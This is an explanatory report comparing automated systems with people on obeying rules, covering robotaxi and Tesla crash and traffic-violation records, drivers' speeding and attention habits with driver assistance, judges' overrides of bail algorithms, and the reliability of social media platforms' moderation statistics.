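An independent study reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 involving driverless-capable cars from several companies. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known company's name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes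 its mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same cities.

Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but about equal in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, but with so few crashes that difference could be due to chance.

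Some of the gap in injuries exists because almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Differences in the roads driven may still explain some of it too, since 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. The researchers couldn't correct for this because they had no mileage by speed limit. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car with a lower rate might still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. None of these problems seems big enough to account for a difference of two thirds or more. The result doesn't extend to other companies, whose mileage is known only to them.

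In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries because of its cars. This figure is the difference between Waymo's injury crashes, about 180, and the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That subtraction treats every Waymo mile as one a human would otherwise have driven. If only half of the miles replaced human driving, the cars would have avoided about 330 crashes. They would have increased the number of injury crashes only if less than 18% of their miles replaced human ones, which is unlikely. Teoh and colleagues point out more generally that extra traffic from robotaxis could shrink or reverse the benefit.

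### Waymo's record on traffic law

Waymo has much better evidence for a low crash rate than for a low violation rate. Teoh and colleagues came closest to measuring violations when they judged whether the Waymo car was the main contributor to each of its 64 crashes. They found that it was in five and might have been in another five. But causing a crash is only a proxy for breaking a rule. If one in a thousand illegal passes of a school bus led to a collision (an invented figure), 25 such passes would cause 0.025 collisions on average and would almost certainly not appear in the crash tables. The tables also leave out Waymo's thousands of parking tickets in San Francisco.

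The school-bus violations arose from a conflict between two aims in Waymo's software: stopping for school buses and not obstructing buses or other priority vehicles. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on to clear the road. The older software had the same instruction about obstruction but did not produce this behaviour, so a compliance rate measured in August would have been out of date by October.

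Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. The Austin school district listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in a letter that NHTSA placed on file. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to assure the district that software updates were in place. Those five are weaker evidence against the remedy than they seem, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may not have had it. Later cases are harder to explain this way. Education Week (2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo car drove past a bus with its stop arm out as a child prepared to cross the street to it.

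Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, about 42 million times a year in the United States, as state officials in charge of school transport estimate from surveys. Austin has unusually good data because all 519 of its school buses have carried cameras since 2024. The cameras record both robotaxis and ordinary cars, so the detection rate should be about the same for each, which is rare in this field. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now sees a little over 7,000. An official there mentioned a drop in repeat offences.

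Comparing violations per vehicle makes robotaxis look worse than comparing them per mile, because robotaxis drive more than ordinary cars. *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*, an opinion column in School Transportation News, calculates that one in 263 ordinary vehicles had illegally passed a school bus, compared with one in four Waymo cars, and concludes that Waymo was 65 times worse per vehicle. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, or about 650 miles for each of the 3,067 cars in the recall. A typical American car drives around 230 miles a week. Adjusting for distance alone reduces the ratio from 65 to about 23.

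It should fall further, because the human figure counts every vehicle in greater Austin, including many that rarely go near the district's buses. Waymo's cars would have had to meet 65 times as many stopped buses as the average car for the two rates to be equal. That seems unlikely, so Waymo probably obeyed this rule less often than people did in those months, though by a much smaller margin than the column's. The district could get a better answer from the cameras by also counting the vehicles that stopped.

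The column also contrasts a repeat-offence rate of 1% among human drivers with the 24 times that Waymo "repeated the mistake". This treats the whole fleet as a single driver, which is accurate in one sense, because every car runs the same software and shares its faults, and an update can correct them all within days. But while a fine can deter a motorist from reoffending, it has no equivalent effect on a robotaxi unless engineers find the cause. In the Austin case of 12 January 2026 described earlier, the immediate cause was the remote assistant's error. NTSB investigators found that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and that four others drove past before the assistant gave the wrong answer and the car moved on.

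NHTSA's query into the recall was open in November 2026. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody reports it and the police act on the report.

Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January 2026 into a Waymo car that struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. Investigators have to determine whether the crash also involved a violation.

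### Tesla's Full Self-Driving and its robotaxis

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, despite its name, is partial automation. It can follow a route, turn, change lanes and park, but the driver must supervise it. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. The agency had 58 reports, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua news agency story carried by 新浪汽车. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. NHTSA also planned to examine how the system behaves at railway crossings.

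Most of the reports seem to describe violations without a crash, which crash statistics would have missed. But they can't be used to calculate a violation rate. There are only 58 reports for 2.88 million cars, but a car can run a red light without anyone complaining to a federal agency, and nobody has published how many red lights the cars encountered with the system on. Nor is there a comparable figure for the same drivers with the system off. It is also unclear how to divide responsibility between the driver and the software. A supervising driver who fails to brake at a red light has broken the law too, and some drivers may have stopped the car just before the software would have committed a violation.

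NHTSA opened the case as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation, which can lead to a recall if the agency finds an unreasonable risk to safety. Tesla updated the software the same week. The update makes a before-and-after comparison possible, but only if Tesla hands over records of how the cars behaved at traffic lights in both periods.

Tesla also runs its own driverless taxis. In October 2026 US regulators were looking at whether these exceed the speed limit near schools, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). This matter was at an earlier stage than the others, as NHTSA was still reviewing a petition covering about 1,000 vehicles and had not yet decided whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

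Speeding should be the easiest violation for a self-driving car to avoid, and Waymo used it as an example to argue that machines drive more lawfully than people. Obeying the limit is harder in school zones than on most roads because the lower limit often applies only at certain hours. School zones are also a good place to measure compliance. A robotaxi must continuously track its speed and position, so its records should show every trip through an active school zone, including trips within the speed limit.

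## Records of how drivers and judges use the systems

Cicchino could tell which Nissans had partial automation, but not whether it was on when they crashed. Cameras and data recorders in a car show when and where the driver switches a system on, and what the driver's hands and eyes do while it runs. They also reveal violations that never lead to a crash. Court files similarly show the risk score's recommendation and the judge's decision.

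### Speeding with cruise control on

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver selects, even if that speed is illegal. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, studied 40 Boston-area drivers, who each had a Volvo S90 or a Range Rover Evoque for about four weeks. Both cars had adaptive cruise control, and the Volvo also had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that adds lane centring. In free-flowing traffic, the chance that drivers were speeding was 77% when they drove manually, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% with Pilot Assist.

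IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) describes this as a 24% increase in the likelihood of speeding on limited-access highways. The change looks much bigger in terms of compliance, since the chance that drivers were keeping to the limit fell from 23% to about 5%. (The odds of speeding, meaning the chance of speeding divided by the chance of not speeding, rose almost sixfold.)

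Drivers who sped also went slightly faster with either system, averaging about 7 mph over the limit compared with 6.1 mph in manual driving, Monfort and colleagues report. The difference was largest in 55 mph zones, at a little more than 1 mph. According to IIHS, a standard formula implies that this raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, other things being equal. They may not be equal, because adaptive cruise control also tends to keep a longer gap to the car ahead. The study didn't cover crashes.

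Part of the increase in speeding may come simply from holding a steady speed. Suppose a driver wants to go about 60 mph where the limit is 55. Without cruise control, the driver might average 60 but drift between 53 and 67, so part of the trip is legal. With cruise control set to 60, the car is over the limit for the whole trip except when slower traffic is in the way, and it returns to 60 once the road clears.

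That can't explain why speeders also went faster. IIHS suggests that the buttons may be part of the reason, because one press raises the set speed by 5 mph. Drivers may also forget to lower the set speed when the limit drops. A car set to 70 mph in a 65 mph zone will be 15 mph over the limit in a 55 mph zone if the driver doesn't change the setting. This would fit the larger effect in 55 mph zones, though nobody has tested it. The British speed limiters described earlier also controlled the throttle, but they took the maximum speed from a map of legal limits, and speeding fell.

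### Learning how to satisfy attention reminders

Most partial automation systems issue reminders when the driver seems not to be watching the road. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on.

At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention with a sensor that registered only steering wheel movement. When the wheel stayed still for too long, a blue light flashed and a message told the driver to turn it slightly. If the driver didn't respond, typically within about 15 seconds, the car sounded warning tones. As a last resort, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers could stop the sequence earlier by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

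| Week | First reminder only, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated warnings, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers were getting 26% more first reminders but 64% fewer escalated warnings. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the tones began. Around the time of a first reminder, they spent more of their time looking away from the road and doing other things than in the first week. They still took a little under three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

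A carmaker that tracked only escalated warnings would have seen steady improvement. The count of first reminders is also misleading, because many went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it. These false alarms made up 80% of first reminders in the first week and 43% in the fourth. If those shares also hold for the reminders that researchers couldn't code from video, reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles. Total first reminders rose by only a quarter because false alarms became rarer.

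The reminders could also distract drivers. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first reminder but 56% of the time during it, mainly because the message appeared on the central screen.

Mueller and colleagues find these results somewhat encouraging because they show that drivers respond to what a safeguard requires. Autopilot required a nudge of the wheel, so drivers learned to nudge it. With a system that tracked their eyes, they might learn to look at the road. Lockouts, the strongest penalty, also became rarer, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. The researchers analysed only the seconds around each reminder, so they can't say whether drivers paid less attention over whole trips.

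### Distraction before and after drivers get used to the system

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, compared assisted with manual driving by the same people. Over three years, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. The researchers used video to measure how much of their time on limited-access roads drivers spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so they analysed the drivers in three groups:

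| Software | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After an update to the steering | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After a further update to the warnings | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers with the two earlier versions of Pilot Assist were less distracted when they used it during the first two weeks, but more distracted with it than without it during the next two. A two-week study would have found only the first result. Drivers with the newest version were distracted nearly a third of the time from the start.

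The early versions provide weak evidence for this reversal. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers with the updated steering used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total, so the 24.7% in the table represents about nine minutes of activity. One or two long meals could account for much of it. Drivers with the newest version used Pilot Assist for 26 hours, but the researchers had recruited them under different rules about motorway driving, and their training stressed the system's benefits, whereas earlier drivers had heard more about its limits. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan could not say for sure that the software changes caused the differences.

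The AAA Foundation also found that drivers' odds of doing something other than driving with their eyes or hands were 80% higher with speed and steering assistance on than in manual driving. The volunteers in the Volvo and Tesla studies drove borrowed cars fitted with cameras, which probably made them more careful than usual, so ordinary owners may be more distracted.

Distraction is only loosely related to breaking the law. Many places ban handling a phone while driving, but few ban eating. Phone use showed no consistent pattern in the Volvo study. Drivers with the original software spent more time manipulating a phone with Pilot Assist on, but those with the updated steering did not touch a phone at all while using Pilot Assist in the last two weeks. The speeding study is therefore much better evidence that assistance increases violations.

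### Judges who override the algorithm

Court records can show whether people do better than a system when they override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, the two kinds of override were similarly common, at about 10% and 9% of all cases.

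A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people overall, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

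As in the studies of New York and Dane County, nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But cases in the city reached judges more or less at random, depending on who was on shift, and some judges released nearly everyone with a score below a given level. The misconduct rate among the people those judges released is therefore close to the rate expected if everyone in that group were released. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate in that group against the misconduct rate of the people released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of score cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's results at each overall release rate.

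By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. The estimates depend heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

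The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The stronger judges overrode it about as often as the weaker ones, and in similar cases, so override rates can't be used to identify the judges who improve on it. The stronger judges seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges.

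Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Their release rates for other defendants fell by about 12 points after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, according to a chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the paper it issued. Stronger judges showed no such drop.

This comes closer than most bail studies to measuring whether judges themselves comply with the law. The law in this city allows judges to consider only facts that bear on the risk of misconduct before trial. A judge can misjudge that risk without breaking the law, but arguably breaks it by detaining a defendant because of somebody else's crime. Court files don't record why a judge overrode the algorithm, so they can't be used to determine how often this happens.

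Angelova and colleagues also point out that the court could lower the misconduct rate among released defendants by releasing everyone. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. If all had been released, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. But the total number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again would have risen from about 13 to 15 for every 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to miss court or offend.

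These results may differ from Dane County's because the algorithm there recommended bail far more often than the judge demanded it, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. The city's algorithm may also have ranked defendants better than Dane County's did. Every judge in the city saw the scores, so the study has no comparison group and cannot show whether providing them helped. It does show that judges would have done better to follow the algorithm's ranking more closely.

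### How judges say they use the scores

Researchers have to interview judges to learn the reasons that files omit. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Judges said they relied on the risk score when they had no time to read the file and when it supported a decision they wanted to make. One said that judges sometimes cite the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wants locked up.

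Judges set the risk score aside when it didn't suit them. In one hearing, a public defender argued for release because the defendant's score was low. The judge interrupted and ordered detention, explaining that the charge, which involved a gun with an extended magazine, outweighed the score. Many hearings in that court opened with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the judge's decisions. When judges then departed from the assessment, they habitually began by saying "despite" and citing the score.

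Esthappan argues that judges use scores to protect themselves. If a judge releases someone who then hurts another person, the judge may appear in the newspaper and, in two of the courts, may lose an election. Nobody holds judges to account in the same way for jailing someone who would have been harmless.

The interviews show that selective use occurs, but not how often or whether it leads to worse decisions. The judge who ordered detention over the gun knew a fact that the score left out, and the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study beat the algorithm by using such facts. Judges may also describe their own habits inaccurately, as the British drivers did. One judge told Esthappan that using the score was like driving with Tesla's Autopilot, which does its job but still needs the driver's hands on the wheel, though the Tesla drivers kept their hands on the wheel less as the weeks went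 by.

### How these habits bias comparisons

Drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, which makes its crash rate per mile look better than it should. Selective use biases speeding comparisons in the opposite direction. People tend to switch on cruise control when the road is clear and speeding is easiest, so a comparison with all manual driving would attribute to the system some speeding that would have happened anyway. Monfort and colleagues reduced this bias by comparing only driving in free-flowing traffic.

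Because judges choose when to follow the algorithm, court records tend to make it look better than it is. Defendants whom judges released against its recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those released in line with it. But the algorithm had rated the first group as riskier, so they would probably have done worse even if every override had been sensible. The gap therefore doesn't prove that judges should have followed the recommendations.

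Short studies are unreliable because people adapt to a system over time. They overstate a system's benefit if people need time to find its weak points or drift back to old habits, as Kentucky's judges may have done, and understate it if people need time to learn to use the system properly. More than half of the Tesla lockouts came in the first week, so a one-week trial would have missed most of the improvement.

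Testing the driving software alone favours the system because it leaves out the driver's reduced attention. Counting only crashes that happen with the system on also favours it if a startled driver takes over just before impact and the crash is recorded as manual. Comparing all crashes of cars with and without the system avoids both problems because it includes crashes caused by inattention in either mode. Mueller lists driver disengagement among the possible unintended consequences of partial automation. Together with extra speeding, disengagement could help explain why cars with partial automation have shown no clear advantage in crash data over cars with emergency braking alone.

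When judges can pass responsibility to the algorithm, they may agree with it more often without deciding any better. An evaluation that treats agreement as success would then make the system look better than it is. Albright found signs in Kentucky that a recommendation reduces the harm a mistake does to the judge. Elections provide another test, because that harm rises before a vote and falls afterwards. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal afterwards, and the misconduct rate had barely changed.

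## What platforms' own enforcement figures can show

Social media companies regularly publish figures on how they enforce their rules. These figures cover far more posts than any trial, but the company that runs the filter also writes the rules and labels and counts the posts. The published totals also lack a comparison group, whereas the Reddit trial and the study of deleted Facebook comments could compare users whom the platform had treated differently.

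### The published measures

The simplest measure is the number of items removed. Meta's version for Facebook and Instagram, "content actioned", also includes posts that Meta covers with a warning. Meta's *Content actioned* (2024) gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. Once Meta detects the link, it removes all 10 million posts, and the figure jumps even though the filter has not improved. The count leaves out posts that Meta blocks before they appear. It also depends on how each platform defines an item, so removing a post with four photos counts as five items on Facebook and one on Instagram.

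The proactive rate, the kind of figure Zuckerberg gave the Senate in 2018, is the share of items the company acted on that it found before any user reported them. For hate speech on Facebook, it rose from 23.6% to more than 97%, according to Facebook (2021), but it leaves out posts that nobody found. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents in which Facebook's researchers estimated that it acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook disputed the criticism, but both figures could be right. If users write 1,000 hateful comments and Facebook removes 40, of which its software found 39 first, the proactive rate is 97.5%, but Facebook has acted on only 4% of the hateful comments.

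The proactive rate can also change when a platform changes how it counts reports. Meta's rate rose for several kinds of violation in late 2023 because the company stopped counting every comment under a reported post as reported, according to its *Corrections and adjustments* (2024).

Users can appeal a removal, and the company restores the post if it agrees with them. Restorations are good evidence that mistakes happened, but many people never appeal, and some can't. From early 2020 to early 2022, Meta was short of reviewers and could not always offer an appeal. It let users who couldn't appeal register their disagreement, but didn't count it.

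Prevalence is the estimated share of views that are of violating content. The company takes a random sample of views and has someone label the content shown. If 7 of every 10,000 sampled views show a violation, prevalence is 0.07%. Facebook (2019) explained that it counts views because a post does harm by being seen, and a few posts get most of the attention. Violations are so rare that the sample has to be large, which makes human labelling expensive. Pinterest therefore uses a language model to label the sample (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

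Prevalence is the most informative of these measures because it includes violations the filter missed. But it doesn't measure users' compliance, because it falls if the platform deletes banned material within an hour instead of a day, or shows it to fewer people, even when people post as much of it as before. It also ignores wrongful removals, so a platform that deleted every post would have a prevalence of zero. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, reflects those mistakes, while recall is the share of violations the filter caught.

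### Why removals rise

Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% break the rules. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly removes 2% of the posts that the rules allow. That makes 9,000 correct removals and 19,800 mistaken ones since, as with the classifier described earlier, allowed posts far outnumber banned ones. The other rows each change one thing about the posts or the filter:

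| | Correct removals | Mistaken removals | Total removals | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 | 1,000 |
| Twice as many violations | 18,000 | 19,600 | 37,600 | 2,000 |
| Better detection (catches 99%) | 9,900 | 19,800 | 29,700 | 100 |
| Stricter threshold (catches 95%, removes 4% of allowed posts) | 9,500 | 39,600 | 49,100 | 500 |
| More error (removes 3% of allowed posts) | 9,000 | 29,700 | 38,700 | 1,000 |
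| Looser threshold (catches 70%, removes 0.5% of allowed posts) | 7,000 | 4,950 | 11,950 | 3,000 |

Removals rise by about a third when users break the rules twice as often, and also when the filter makes more mistakes. Better detection, the one clear improvement, raises removals by only 3%. In the last row, the platform requires more confidence before it acts, and mistakes fall by 75% while missed violations triple.

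Restorations would reveal little of this. If users successfully appealed 5% of the filter's mistaken removals at the starting point, the platform would restore 990 posts. That is 3.4% of all removals, although 69% of removals were mistaken.

### YouTube in spring 2020

In March 2020 YouTube began sending many of its reviewers home because of Covid-19. Its software normally flags videos for people to check, and each quarter the reviewers clear millions of them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers could handle or let the software remove videos without review. YouTube chose the second and expected more mistakes.

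| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored (calculated) | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), and the appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives a lower first-quarter figure of 5.6 million, which fits better with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

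Removals roughly doubled and restorations roughly quadrupled, so a removal in the second quarter was about twice as likely to be reversed. The number of mistaken removals is much less certain. If YouTube was right to restore those 163,000 videos, it made at least that many mistakes. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, it made 5.7 million, 35 times as many. The true number is probably in between, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

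YouTube pointed out that people appealed fewer than 3% of removals. But uploaders had less reason to appeal because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalty against a channel, for most videos that no person had reviewed. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), software was the first to detect 95% of the removed videos. This share, called the proactive rate, was high even though YouTube knew it was making more mistakes that quarter.

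By September YouTube was bringing human reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines couldn't be as precise as people. Nieman Lab (2020) quotes the newspaper's report that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and people stuck at home may have uploaded more videos or different ones. More uploads could explain more removals, but they wouldn't easily explain why twice the share of appeals succeeded. When YouTube dropped the human check, it also chose to accept lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The figures can't separate the effect of automation from that choice. Software has also improved since then, and by 2025 Meta was reporting that language models did better than people in some policy areas.

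### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta cut back its automatic detection on 7 January 2025, limiting it to severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and relied more on user reports for the rest. It also relaxed some of its rules, for example by allowing users to call gay people mentally ill, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, a Reuters story.

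According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, so it switched off some of its least accurate systems, raised the confidence threshold for removals by others, and sometimes added further layers of review. The report says that Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Removals, the proactive rate, appeals and restorations all fell across a range of policy areas. Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%.

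A company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if each removal is as likely to be wrong as before, so precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better test than the number of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave this figure for the first time, putting it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The December 2024 estimate implied 80% to 90%, so precision has probably improved, though by much less than a 75% cut in mistakes suggests. The two estimates may also cover different removals. An error rate of one in ten still meant 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*,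 an article in The Post Millennial, a conservative news site.

Meta's reports describe prevalence as largely unchanged in most areas. That may be fair from one report to the next, but the figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook look different side by side:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
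| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence in this category roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta attributes part of the first rise to its new approach. The largest rise came when the labelling changed, so nobody can tell from these figures how much more violence people saw. Prevalence changed less in other categories. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026.

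SMEX (2025), a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that figures from before and after January 2025 can't be compared because the rules changed too. A post that Meta now allows no longer counts as a violation, so prevalence can fall while people see the same posts. This objection is strong for hateful speech, where Meta rewrote the rules. SMEX also argues that weaker detection leaves violations uncounted. That is true of removals but not of prevalence, which is estimated from a sample that includes views of posts the filter never flagged.

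The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, said the changes "were announced hastily". In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board asked Meta to assess whether less automatic detection would have uneven effects, especially in countries in crisis, which a global average can't show. In the same round of decisions, the Board ordered Meta to remove three posts that had called for violence against immigrants and Muslims during the British riots of 2024. Posts like these could matter a great deal in one town without changing a worldwide prevalence figure. Meta's largest claimed improvements also concern only the United States, and the Board says that 95% of users live elsewhere.

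### When the company keeps the count

An outside auditor can check some aspects of a platform's enforcement figures. The accounting firm EY assessed Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated under the specified criteria, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). That finding supports the arithmetic, but it doesn't establish whether the criteria were the right ones or whether reviewers interpreted the rules correctly.

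Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. This catches careless slips, but all three follow the same policies and could misunderstand them in the same way. Automation can make the problem worse. Meta credits language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced that the next reports would also use AI to help measure prevalence. If the model that removes posts and the model that labels the sample both miss a certain kind of image, those images stay on the site and are not counted in the prevalence estimate.

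Three Meta employees have proposed a check that needs no sample. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, start from the fact that each justified restoration is a mistake the company has admitted. Restorations therefore set a minimum for the error rate:

error rate ≥ (1 − share of restorations that were unjustified) × restorations ÷ removals

In their example, a platform removes a million posts and restores 47,000 of them. If every restoration was justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate of no more than 3% would have broken its promise unless more than 36% of the restorations were unjustified. The minimum holds even if the people who appeal are unusual, because wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only raise the error rate. Applied to YouTube's second quarter of 2020, the formula gives a minimum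 of about 1.4%.

But a low minimum proves nothing, and a company can lower it by rejecting more appeals. The check also works only if the company set a target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues note that European law requires platforms to publish their accuracy but not to commit to a target.

### The European database of moderation decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database and to publish summary reports. Outsiders can compare the two records because they should describe the same decisions.

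Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements about moderation decisions that eight large platforms submitted to the EU's DSA Transparency Database between September 2023 and January 2024. The platforms had automated the vast majority of the decisions and applied 99% of them in the same way across Europe. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of the database's first 100 days, found widespread inconsistencies, most of all at X.

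From July 2025 the European Commission required all platforms to use the same reporting template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first such reports with 630 million database entries from the second half of that year. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, the two records should match:

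| | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Platforms' records of automation are also unreliable. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, yet it dated nearly all its decisions to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible for human reviewers. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. Any overall figure for the share of automated decisions, including Papaevangelou and Votta's, therefore depends on how each company labels its decisions.

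Platforms also had to report how accurate their automated systems are:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
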